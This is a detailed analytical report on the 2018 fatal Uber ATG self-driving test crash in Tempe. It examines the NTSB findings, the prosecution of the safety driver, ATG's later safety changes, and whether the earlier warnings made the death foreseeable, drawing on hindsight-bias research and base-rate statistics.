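None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions intervention rates or Miller's email. Both had been public for at least 11 months when the NTSB adopted its report.

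Neither the text of the Operations factual report nor its list of nine attachments mentions Miller or takeover rates, although the report covers ATG's safety culture and would have been the natural place for his email. The attachments include the outside review of ATG's safety culture and Uber's account of its approach to safety. Uber said it had included Miller's concerns in its review after the crash, so some of his points may have reached investigators that way. The NTSB's summaries of the reviews do not name him, and it is unclear whether investigators asked for his email.

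The NTSB based its criticism of ATG on the car's data, company policies, interviews and ATG's own records. Its criticism therefore does not depend on Miller's disputed collision rate, but the report also does not confirm his figures. The NTSB and Miller relied on different evidence, but both criticised the loss of the second operator and the poor supervision.

### The decision not to charge Uber

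The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had a conflict of interest because it had previously worked with Uber, so Yavapai County's prosecutors took over the decision on charges. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She said her office had reviewed the evidence thoroughly but gave no reasons for the conclusion.

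The most likely obstacle to charging the company was that ATG's car met federal and state requirements and ATG's rules banned what Vasquez appeared to have done. Prosecutors would have had to show that ATG's supervision was bad enough to be a crime, even though no regulation covered how it should supervise. Polk's conclusion is therefore plausible, but she reached it eight months before the NTSB published its criticism of ATG. In her letter she addressed only the corporation and did not say whether she had considered charging individual managers.

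Once Uber was cleared, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to the county to consider other charges. The office that had stepped aside because of its ties to Uber then prosecuted one of the company's former employees. A different office had cleared Uber, so this doesn't show favouritism, but it made Polk's silence about her reasons for clearing the company more unfortunate.

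Polk also recommended that an expert analyse the crash video, which she thought probably misrepresented the scene. She wanted to know what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. This was important because Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15, and in the video Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

In a police test four nights after the crash, an officer drove the car towards a colleague in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and saw her from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so an operator at 45 mph would probably have seen her from a shorter distance. But 637 feet is almost twice the distance at which the car's sensors first detected Herzberg, so darkness alone does not convincingly explain the crash.

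### The case against Vasquez

A grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide, a felony that carried at least a year in prison. Prosecutors argued that she was ultimately responsible because her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, according to GadgetBlog's *Uber safety driver involved in fatal self-driving car crash pleads guilty*.

Prosecutors had a strong case against Vasquez. Her training had prepared her for jaywalkers, and she knew about the phone ban. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch television images and requires them to take due care to avoid pedestrians. Whatever ATG's managers had done, Vasquez could have watched the road, and the NTSB estimated that this would probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

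Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. According to GadgetBlog, prosecutors had asked for that sentence and the defence had asked for six months. ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Her three-year probation ended in July 2026, unless the court changed the term. If she met its conditions, the offence should now count as a misdemeanour. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she had been looking at or how much ATG's decisions reduced her guilt.

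### Whether the blame fell on the right person

Visual Expert, the website that criticised the investigations, questions why the NTSB named Vasquez as the probable cause and ATG only as a contributing factor. It argues that her circumstances made her complacent, so the cause should lie with those who created them, including ATG and Arizona.

Vasquez had the least power over those circumstances. She did not decide that operators would work alone, that the car would wait a second before emergency braking, or that supervisors would seldom watch the footage. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision the "last link of a long chain" of decisions, according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine.

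Complacency only partly excuses Vasquez, because the show was already streaming when the car reached public roads. If she was watching it, as seems likely, she took a serious risk with other people's lives, and prosecutors had good reason to charge her. But her conviction did little to hold ATG's managers responsible for the conditions that made such behaviour more likely and harder to detect.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). Uber laid off Vasquez and other operators after it closed its Arizona programme in May 2018. Eric Meyhofer was still head of ATG that November.

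### The two safety reviews

After grounding its cars, ATG carried out an internal review and hired the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, to lead an outside review of its safety culture. The Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues* gives its publication date as 30 October 2018.

The outside reviewers told ATG to set up a safety management system and make unannounced checks on operators. Safe Autonomy (2018), a blog on self-driving car safety, noted that the review concentrated on safety culture and the supervision of road tests. It suggested that these might turn out to be the root causes, a year before the NTSB reached a similar view.

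Nat Beuse, who became ATG's head of safety, defended the old programme at a car-industry conference. He said people thought "we were doing something way crazy", but the internal review found otherwise, according to WardsAuto's *Uber Improves ‘Safety Culture’ in Aftermath of Fatal AV Accident*.

According to the NTSB's summary, the internal review recommended that ATG "consistently require" software to pass its test-track trials before going on the road, which suggests that ATG had not always done so. The review also recommended building risk management into every part of the operation and setting clear rules on the use of personal devices in the cars, for both work and private purposes. The last recommendation gives some support to what Vasquez's lawyers said about work phones, though it does not show what was on her screen.

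In 2017, shortly before the crash, ATG was also looking for better ways to define safety and asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to help develop a framework for the safety of automated vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics*. This research on measuring safety did not lead anyone to watch the camera footage.

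### What changed by December 2018

ATG returned to public roads on 20 December 2018. It attributed its changes to the reviews and continued development. The table pairs the changes with earlier warnings on the same subject.

| Change | Earlier warning | What the change required |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators in every car, both watching for hazards | Employees' objections in 2017 and Miller's email | More staff or fewer cars |
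| A camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and notifies a supervisor | 18 phone violations in 11 months | Equipment from an outside supplier |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | ATG knew that it switched off during automated driving | New radar frequencies and an agreed order of priority |
| No action suppression, and hard braking even if it can only soften an impact | Engineers' November 2017 email about limiting emergency manoeuvres | Software changes and gradual testing |
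| Software that allows for jaywalking and remembers an object's earlier positions | Engineers' reported knowledge that the software misjudged pedestrians | Software changes |
| A limit of 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh | Frequent takeovers and Miller's call for a much smaller fleet | An instruction to staff |
| Any employee can report a concern and ask for testing to stop | Miller's proposal to let anyone ground the fleet | A new procedure |
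| No more than four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two | ATG's February 2018 memo on tired operators | More staff or fewer miles |

Miller wanted employees to be able to ground the cars themselves, but ATG only let them request it. The Los Angeles Times said staff were already using an anonymous reporting system, which may have helped those who feared for their jobs. One former employee had told Business Insider that he believed he lost his job because he was a "squeaky wheel" about safety.

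ATG also set up a separate safety department and moved operational safety and training out of the operations department. The people responsible for stopping unsafe tests no longer reported to the manager who ran them. Operators, now called "mission specialists", received at least 30 hours of new training, including training in how to communicate with the person beside them.

ATG tested its September 2018 software in a simulation of the Tempe crash. The software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but ATG ran the test itself, and its engineers had had six months to fix the faults that this crash exposed. The test doesn't show how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard.

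### What ATG could have done earlier

Several of these changes needed no new technology. Within days, ATG could have lowered the speed limit, put two people in each car or let employees ask for a halt. Another company supplied the gaze-monitoring system, so ATG did not have to invent one. *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* (2018), a post on Brad Templeton's blog 4brad, argues that Uber had failed badly by not building a system to alert an inattentive operator.

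The software and braking changes are less clear evidence that ATG could have acted earlier. ATG finished them within nine months, but by then its engineers knew from the fatal crash exactly what to fix. The fleet was also off the road, so the work did not reduce test mileage.

ATG also tested the new emergency braking under much easier conditions, with its cars travelling at no more than 25 mph. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. But a slow car needs hard braking less often, so this is little evidence of whether the same software would have worked at 45 mph in Tempe.

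The speed limit made a large difference by itself. If the software again recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, a car travelling at 25 mph would be about 13 metres away and could stop in about 11, with the new limit on jerk and a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². At the speed of the Tempe crash, the same braking would still have ended in an impact at about 23 mph. ATG could have had much of this protection at any time by driving more slowly.

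That would have meant giving up most of the programme's mileage, because ATG could not have driven tens of thousands of miles a week on a one-mile loop. It would also have had to postpone its driverless service. The quick changes therefore show that ATG could have tested more safely in 2017, but not that it could have done so while keeping its schedule.

### The slower changes and the sale of ATG

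The safety management system was a much longer project. In May 2019 ATG told the NTSB that fully implementing it would take four or five years. The outside reviewers had warned that it would be slow, citing James Reason, a British expert on human error, who wrote that a safety culture grows gradually out of practical measures and shared learning.

Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, told the Los Angeles Times that safety had never been Uber's first priority and that the company would have to take the work seriously. Safe Autonomy called the system safety part of Uber's 2018 safety report "for the most part aspirational", with more about plans than about what the cars could already do.

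The NTSB was more positive, and considered the organisational changes potentially the most valuable in the long term. It recommended that ATG finish the safety management system, and told the Senate that it was still concerned about other developers' safety culture.

ATG kept to its one-mile loop until at least November 2019. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* later reported that ATG's cars were back on the road in Pittsburgh, Dallas, Washington and Toronto. In August 2020 ATG published an updated safety report with a framework for its safety case and details of an independent advisory board, according to Claims Journal (2020).

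Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle company, in December 2020. A month earlier, rstuartcih (2020) had answered the title question of *Why Would Uber Sell Its Autonomous Driving Group?* by quoting the NTSB's findings on ATG's safety culture. Cost is at least as plausible a motive, since ATG was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year without a commercial driverless service, though the crash had also set the programme back. At the time of the sale, ATG was about a year and a half into the four or five years it had expected to need for its safety management system.

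## Whether the warnings pointed to this crash

Most of the changes ATG made before it returned to the road addressed weaknesses that people in the company already knew about when its cars were driving in Tempe. That does not settle whether they could have foreseen Herzberg's death, because the warnings could have been sound and still had little to do with the crash.

### The five warnings compared

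| Warning | Who knew, and when | Match with the crash | What it called for | What ATG did before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent takeovers | ATG's managers throughout, and news readers from March 2017 | Loose: the software was immature, but the rate gave no clue to operators' attention | Strong safeguards until the software improved | Set a target of 13 miles per intervention |
| One operator instead of two | Managers and the employees who objected, autumn 2017 | Close: a lone operator stopped watching the road | A second person or another check on attention | Retrained operators and went ahead |
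| Phone violations | Supervisors, April 2017 to February 2018 | Very close: the operator was looking towards a phone | Random checks of camera footage | Dismissed nine operators and retrained nine |
| Limits in braking and prediction | Engineers, who limited emergency braking in November 2017 | Very close for braking, looser for prediction | Lower speeds or an earlier alert to the operator | Restored some of the car's ability to swerve |
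| Miller's email and the crash record | Seven executives and lawyers from 13 March 2018; staff who kept the records from September 2016 | Mixed: Miller asked for a second operator, but most recorded crashes were of another kind | Two operators, a smaller fleet and prompt reviews | Promised Miller a review |

ATG responded to each warning in some way, but none of its responses made it more likely that somebody would notice an operator looking down.

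Arizona's officials do not appear in the table because they had not asked the companies testing there for safety information. Federal investigators learned that no state body had collected any, according to IEEE Spectrum.

### General and specific warnings

In the Mill Avenue crash, the software misjudged a pedestrian, the car withheld hard braking, Volvo's own braking system was off, and the operator was looking down. A warning was specific to this crash if it concerned at least one of these problems. A general warning gave reason to think the programme was dangerous, but it would have applied equally well to many other accidents.

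Suppose a test car had instead run a red light in Pittsburgh and hit a cyclist, although an alert operator braked as soon as she could. The takeover rate, the damaged cars and the red light that a test car ran in San Francisco would all have looked like obvious warnings, while the phone violations would have seemed irrelevant. By this test, the takeover rate was a general warning and the phone violations were specific to the Tempe crash.

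The engineers' November 2017 email is the most specific document. In it they identified the problem that mattered in the Mill Avenue crash, a person in the driver's seat responding slowly or not at all, although they were worried about needless braking.

Engineers' knowledge of the problems with pedestrian prediction was less specific than it sounds. Software team leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week, from minor to serious, according to Business Insider, and trouble with pedestrians' paths was one of them. The developer who had foreseen a pedestrian death was worried about a toddler in a car park, which he called "our scenario", and the Tempe crash was different.

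News outlets quoted complaints in Miller's email about damaged cars, poor operators and near misses, and the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* adds that senior managers left incident logs unreviewed for days or weeks. None of the published extracts mentions phones, pedestrians or the braking rules, but his request for a second operator did concern a factor in the crash.

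There may have been another email that week. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* describes one that a safety driver sent to ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer. A former engineer said drivers felt that they were "being asked to drive around in circles" and that their feedback changed nothing. They also complained about long hours and vague instructions, but above all about working alone. The article could be loosely describing Miller's email, which also reached Meyhofer within days of the crash and objected to lone operators. But Miller managed operations for the trucks, and the complaints are quite different in tone. If there were two emails, Meyhofer was warned about lone operators twice in a week by people in different parts of his division.

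### The case that ATG could have foreseen it

The best evidence comes from ATG's own rules, which show that it had anticipated almost every part of the crash individually. It banned phones because it expected them to distract operators, trained operators to look out for jaywalkers because it expected its cars to encounter them, and told operators to keep their hands over the wheel because it expected the software to fail suddenly.

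The braking rules and the weaknesses in prediction were present on every automated trip, and Volvo's system was always off, so the crash did not require an unlikely coincidence. It required only that a pedestrian who was hard for the software to classify walk into the car's path while the operator was looking away. Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time her car was moving that night, so if a pedestrian stepped out at a random moment, there was roughly a one in three chance that she would be looking down. Many of her glances, however, were short enough to leave her time to react.

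Experts outside the company had also doubted that the human backup would work. CityLab quotes John Leonard, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who told the *New York Times* in 2017, the year before the crash, that it was "a fallacy" to think a human could be a reliable backup. He was not talking about ATG in particular.

The case that the warnings pointed to this crash has become stronger since the first week. Six days after the crash, Morris argued that there had been warning signs for more than a year, and listed the red light in San Francisco, the frequent takeovers, the 2017 rollover, the collision in Pittsburgh and the loss of the second operator. Only the last of these concerned something that contributed to this crash. The public did not yet know about the 18 phone violations, the unchecked footage or the engineers' email. If investigators had found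 only more general problems, it would be easier to dismiss the list as bad news about a company whose car had just killed someone.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003).

In one version of his first experiment, 100 students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He divided them at random into five groups of 20. One group did not learn how the war ended. Each of the other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of four endings as true. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

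| Ending | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate after reading that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The students thought whichever ending they had read about was more likely, even when it was false. Fischhoff ran six such tests with four stories, which gave 24 comparisons. The estimated likelihood rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The effect was largest for the endings that had seemed least likely, which suggests that people judging a rare event such as a fatal crash are especially prone to this error.

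Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One group of Hebrew-speaking students rated how relevant it was that British officers had learned caution after some defeats. Those who had read that the British won gave it 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." These results are a reason to give less weight to Ryan Kelley's remark to CityLab about the crash, "We saw this coming", even if he was sincere.

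FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, although they did find a small effect when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), may be an earlier version of the same study, since its title and the sentence reporting its result are nearly identical to Seda's. Both Chen's and Seda's teams repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people knew the ending but had to answer as if they did not. Anyone judging ATG today is in that position, so the size of the bias here is uncertain, but it would be rash to assume there is none.

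Evidence from before the crash on 18 March is stronger, because hindsight could not have influenced it. This includes the phone ban, the training with dummies and the engineers' email. Employees' objections to solo driving are weaker evidence, because the two people who described them to the *New York Times* did so after Herzberg had died. The employees who told Business Insider what engineers had known also spoke after the crash. Miller wrote his email before it, but hindsight may have influenced the choice to pay attention to that email.

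A second reply is that a precaution can be worth taking even if the accident is unlikely. Reviewing ten minutes of footage a week for each of ATG's 400 or so operators would have taken about 67 hours a week, slightly less than two full-time jobs, and might have cost $200,000 a year. US transport officials at the time valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the reviews would have been worth their cost if they prevented one death every 50 years. At 70,000 miles a week, a fleet as safe as ordinary drivers would have killed someone about every 23 years, so the reviews would have needed to prevent slightly less than half of those deaths. If the fleet was ten times as dangerous, preventing about one in 22 would have been enough.

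The same calculation gives less support for keeping a second operator in each car, which would have cost $3 million to $5 million a year across the fleet. That expense would have been justified only if it prevented a death every two to three years, and the fleet would have had to be roughly ten times as dangerous as ordinary drivers for that to happen. These calculations leave out injuries and the fact that pedestrians in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test. Even so, the argument that the danger is clearer in hindsight defends the decision to remove the second operator much better than it defends the failure to watch the footage.

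It is also harmful to exaggerate how obvious the danger was. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they had to learn. A manager at another company who thinks that ATG missed an obvious danger may be too confident of noticing a similar one.

### Test programmes without a death

Another objection is that we look for warnings at Uber because its car killed someone. Bosch and Mercedes also reported a takeover about every mile, and Waymo also used lone drivers, but none of them had a death. If the same signals were common at companies without a death, they were poor predictors of one.

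Most of those companies drove too few miles for a meaningful comparison. ATG had one death in about three million miles. If Bosch's cars had been as dangerous, the chance of a death in the 983 miles Bosch drove in California in 2016 would have been about one in 3,000. Waymo drove about 636,000 miles there in a year, and at ATG's rate it would still have had about an 80% chance of no deaths. The absence of deaths in the other programmes is therefore little evidence that they were safer.

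For the same reason, nobody can use these figures to show that frequent takeovers lead to deaths. The objection therefore holds against treating the takeover rate as a warning of this crash. It is weaker against treating the combination of conditions at ATG as a warning, because lone operators there supervised immature software over tens of thousands of miles a week with hardly any checks on their attention. Waymo also used lone drivers, but they supervised much better software.

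Later, after five years and about $2.5 billion of investment, ATG's cars could not go more than half a mile without a problem, according to Efrati, a reporter at The Information. A manager wrote to Dara Khosrowshahi that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us". That email was longer than Miller's and went to a more senior person, and the cars seem to have performed at least as badly as in 2018. But Uber sold ATG soon afterwards, and there is no record of a second death.

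This is good evidence that an alarming email and a struggling car do not by themselves predict a fatal crash. It does not show that the earlier warnings were also false alarms, because by then ATG had brought back the second operator and added the other protections missing in Tempe, and the manager was complaining mainly about lack of progress. Employees at other companies have presumably written similar emails that never became public because nothing happened, so whether Miller's details were right matters much more than the fact that Miller sent a warning.

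### What one death says about the rate

US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. ATG's cars had driven about three million miles in automated mode. For a fleet as safe as the average driver, the expected number of deaths over that distance would be 0.036. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.036), or about 3.5%.

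That makes it unlikely, but far from impossible, that ATG's supervised cars were as safe as ordinary drivers and had bad luck. The next table shows the chance of exactly one death in three million miles at several possible death rates.

| ATG's true death rate, compared with ordinary drivers | Expected deaths in three million miles | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.036 | 3.5% |
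| 10 times as high | 0.36 | 25% |
| 28 times as high | 1 | 37% |
| 100 times as high | 3.6 | 10% |

The best single estimate is 28 times the ordinary rate, but the death is also quite compatible with ten or a hundred times, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 155 times. Even at the best-fitting rate, the death would be only about 11 times as probable as at the ordinary rate. Someone who had good reason beforehand to think ATG's testing was safe should be much less sure after one death, but would not have to abandon that view.

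The 3.5% chance of a death at the ordinary rate covers all road users, because the death of a passenger or another driver would have raised the same questions. Counting only pedestrians, who are about one in six of those killed on US roads, would lower the chance to about 0.6% and exaggerate how surprising the crash was. The 3.5% figure is probably somewhat too high, because ATG drove mainly on city streets, which have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads.

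However, several companies were testing, and whichever had the first death would have come under this scrutiny. If they had driven ten million miles between them at the ordinary death rate, there would have been about an 11% chance of at least one death. A figure like that is the right starting point for asking whether self-driving tests in general were unusually deadly, though someone who already had specific reasons to worry about ATG can fairly use the 3.5%.

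The base rate cannot establish that the crash was foreseeable, because when a programme has its first death depends on chance as well as on how careful the programme is. But it does rule out one argument in ATG's favour, that human drivers would also have caused about one death in three million miles.

### The rear-end crashes

ATG's crash record gave managers some reason to be reassured. In most of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle rear-ended a test car, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

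The operators' record also looked good. If critical interventions stayed at about one every 200 miles, operators made about 15,000 of them in three million miles, and the test cars hit something only twice. A manager could reasonably have concluded that operators almost never missed anything serious.

Vasquez's history gives that view some support. She had spent 152 hours in automated mode, or perhaps 3,000 to 4,500 miles. At one critical situation every 200 miles, she would have faced between 15 and 22. If she had looked down for a third of the time on every shift, she would probably have missed several, but the NTSB found no reportable crash on her driving record. Either her usual loop was much easier than ATG's average route, or she had paid more attention on earlier shifts. If she had paid more attention earlier, random checks would have been less likely to catch her looking down.

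The lack of earlier deaths was much weaker evidence of safety. When no deaths have occurred in a given number of miles, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about three divided by that number. With no deaths in nearly three million miles, ATG's rate could have been as high as one per million miles, more than 80 times that of ordinary drivers. To show that its testing was as safe as ordinary driving, ATG would have needed about 250 million miles without a death, or almost 70 years of testing at its late 2017 pace.

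One of the 37 entries also resembles the crash on Mill Avenue. A test car in automated mode hit a bent bollard that stuck out of a bicycle lane into the car's lane. Herzberg, too, was partly in the car's lane when the software planned to steer around her. The NTSB did not say when or why the car hit the bollard, and a minor collision would not have suggested to anyone that a pedestrian might be killed. But it deserved a careful look because neither the software nor the operator prevented it.

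Rear-end crashes, the most common type, may have encouraged ATG to weaken a protection that Herzberg needed. If other drivers keep running into a company's cars, needless braking looks like the main danger, and the obvious remedy is to brake less. When engineers limited hard braking in November 2017, one of their stated reasons was that other drivers might not be paying attention. Nothing published links their decision to the crash record, but they would have had good reason to consider it.

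### The crash in recent scholarship

Researchers writing in 2026 have mostly used the crash to illustrate larger arguments, and they emphasise different causes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, starts with the software, which misclassified Herzberg and did not brake in time, and adds that the driver was inattentive and oversight was weak. Among other remedies, it proposes making a system act cautiously when it meets something unfamiliar and testing it on rare events, and both suit this case well. If ATG's car had slowed down while its software kept changing Herzberg's label, it would have begun slowing about two seconds before it recognised an emergency.

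*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics (2026)* presents the crash as a failure of human supervision. It quotes an account in which the operator, Vasquez, had nothing to do for 19 minutes and so became tired and trusted the machine too much. This is only partly right, because watching the road was a task, the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and her longest glance away, of 26.5 seconds, came before those 19 minutes began. In the same account, both criminal and civil liability fall on her, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

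*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares the crash with disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of Air France flight 447. It describes operators in such cases as "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame when a complex system fails. This fairly describes how the law treated Vasquez, but it concerns what happened after the crash. The paper's separate category of poor risk perception is more relevant to what ATG could have known, because it covers cases where information is scattered and an organisation drifts towards failure.

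### Why ATG did not do more

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite known problems. The process, which she called the *normalization of deviance*, does not require anyone to intend harm. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) explains it, people depart from a safety norm, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions they come to see the departure as normal.

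ATG's handling of near misses fits this closely. Packt reports that someone told Miller such incidents happened all the time, and that person had evidently stopped seeing a near-crash as unusual. But this is a single remark, known only from Miller, and it does not show how senior managers thought.

The rarity of camera checks fits too, because ATG had come to accept it. The Tempe trainer remembered managers' checks dropping off, which suggests that standards slipped gradually. But ATG had not come to accept phone use, since it still punished the people it caught.

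Vaughan's idea does not explain the two biggest decisions, because neither was a gradual slide. ATG removed the second operator over about two months as a deliberate change of policy, and the engineers announced the braking limits in an email that gave their reasons. Habits also had little time to form, since the crash came about five months after the first decision and four months after the second.

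Vaughan also described *structural secrecy*, in which the division of work keeps safety information from the people who need it. This fits ATG better. The engineer who said that teams disabled features without one another's knowledge also told Business Insider that a team might not hear when a feature failed on the test track or when drivers reported that a car was driving badly. Teams ran their own track tests, and nobody oversaw testing as a whole. Miller wanted more staff to have access to the incident database, which suggests too few had it. But structural secrecy cannot explain what happened after 13 March, because Miller's email that day told the head of ATG and its head of software about many of the problems.

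The British sociologist Barry Turner made the related argument in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters have an incubation period, in which events that conflict with people's beliefs about danger build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. He also argued that attention to a familiar problem can distract an organisation from a more dangerous one.

That second point fits ATG closely. For weeks its software meetings kept returning to the car's false alarms over tree branches, and Jon Thomason, the head of software, angrily demanded a solution. These false alarms were irritating and easy to see. The crash on Mill Avenue involved the opposite problem, in which the car failed to react to a person. False alarms were a real hazard and worth working on, but that work could easily have made failures to react seem less urgent.

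Turner's incubation period fits less well, because employees did notice individual dangers and some of them complained. The combination seems to have gone unnoticed. Within a few months ATG had limited the car's emergency braking and removed the second operator, while Volvo's system was already off and hardly anyone was watching the footage. No published document from before the crash lists all four together. ATG had no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing, so it is quite plausible that nobody had made such a list, but we cannot be sure.

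Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested a simpler explanation in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to judge a manager who made the same decisions in every case but whose space mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than those who did not.

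ATG had the conditions for this mistake. On Miller's figures there were about 75 near misses a day, and nearly all of them ended harmlessly. Its main measure of progress also rewarded miles without a takeover, and Uber later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". But nobody has published evidence that near misses made managers more confident. The managers may instead have been overwhelmed by the number of reports.

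The remaining possibility is that ATG's leaders understood the danger and accepted it to keep to their schedule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* calls this the "amoral calculator" model. There were motives besides the fear that Khosrowshahi would close the programme. According to Business Insider, directors earned around $1 million a year, and some staff received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had since ended them. Several people also said that Meyhofer became frustrated with anyone he saw as a naysayer, which would have discouraged others from raising problems.

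The employees themselves disagreed about how conscious the mistakes were, and no published document shows a manager weighing a likely death against a deadline.
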